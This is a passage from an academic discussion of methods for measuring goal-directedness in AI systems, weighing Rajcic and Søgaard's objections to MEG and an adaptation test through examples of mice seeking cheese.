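In the first case, there is no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for it from one wandering about. MEG gives both mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, and that all behaviour is therefore equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. They make a similar point about a stone, which can't move, and about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

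I don't think this is a serious problem for MEG if we treat the score as a measure of evidence. A room without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so 0 is the right score. It isn't a problem for the adaptation test either, because the experimenter can add cheese. But neither method will detect a system's desire for something that nobody can provide or imitate.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that it is unclear how precisely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. If a goal is to make a list of statements true, we can always add another statement to get a more specific goal, and they ask how a measure could tell the two goals apart.

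This affects the adaptation test, but the test can settle many of these cases. We can offer the mouse a piece of yellow plastic, swap the Cheddar for Brie, or feed it beforehand. If two goals call for different policies in a situation we can create, they will lead to different adaptations there. But we can always think of another distinction, and no experimenter can test them all. She can also test only the distinctions that her variables record, so the result depends on her frame, as Abel and colleagues argued about agency in general. An experiment can show that a mouse wants cheese and not yellow things, but it can't establish the one complete description of what the mouse wants, though for most purposes we don't need one.

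In their third case, two mice look for the same cheese. The mice move simultaneously, and each can see the other's decision. Each decision therefore depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a cycle, which MEG doesn't allow. If the mice are competing, each also has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has lost the scent. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes computationally intractable when agents influence one another, because the computation required by known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

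Part of the difficulty comes from the example's setup. If the mice move simultaneously, neither can see the other's move before choosing its own. Each can still know how the other tends to behave, but then the cycle is between their decision rules, as it was for the worker and the firm. The adaptation test can handle that cycle by fixing one mouse's rule at a time, without solving the whole game.

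The cooperative version of the example is harder for Kenton and colleagues' method to handle. If both mice benefit when either finds the cheese, and the graph represents this shared benefit with one variable, Algorithm 2 merges the mice into one agent, as it did with the human and the robot in the assistance game.

A more general argument underlies these cases. On Dennett's view, describing a system as having goals is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. Several descriptions may predict it equally well, and our choice among them can depend on context. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a researcher who starts from Dennett can't also claim to measure a property that the system has by itself; the score describes how well a model fits the system.

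This is right about the methods in this section, and Orseau and colleagues say much the same about theirs. It applies less to the adaptation test, whose result depends on a frame but not on whether anyone finds it useful to talk about the mouse's goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to work out from each classifier's weights which task it had learned, but their probes did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that different weights can serve the same goal, so there is no single pattern to find. Arghal and colleagues did read the position of the goal square from a model's activity. This isn't a counterexample, because the square was in the prompt and a model could represent it without trying to reach it.

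Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour develops under different constraints. They want to study features such as persistence and causal intervention without assuming that a system has an internal goal. An experimenter who can vary the constraints can also vary the effects of a system's actions and check whether its policy changes.
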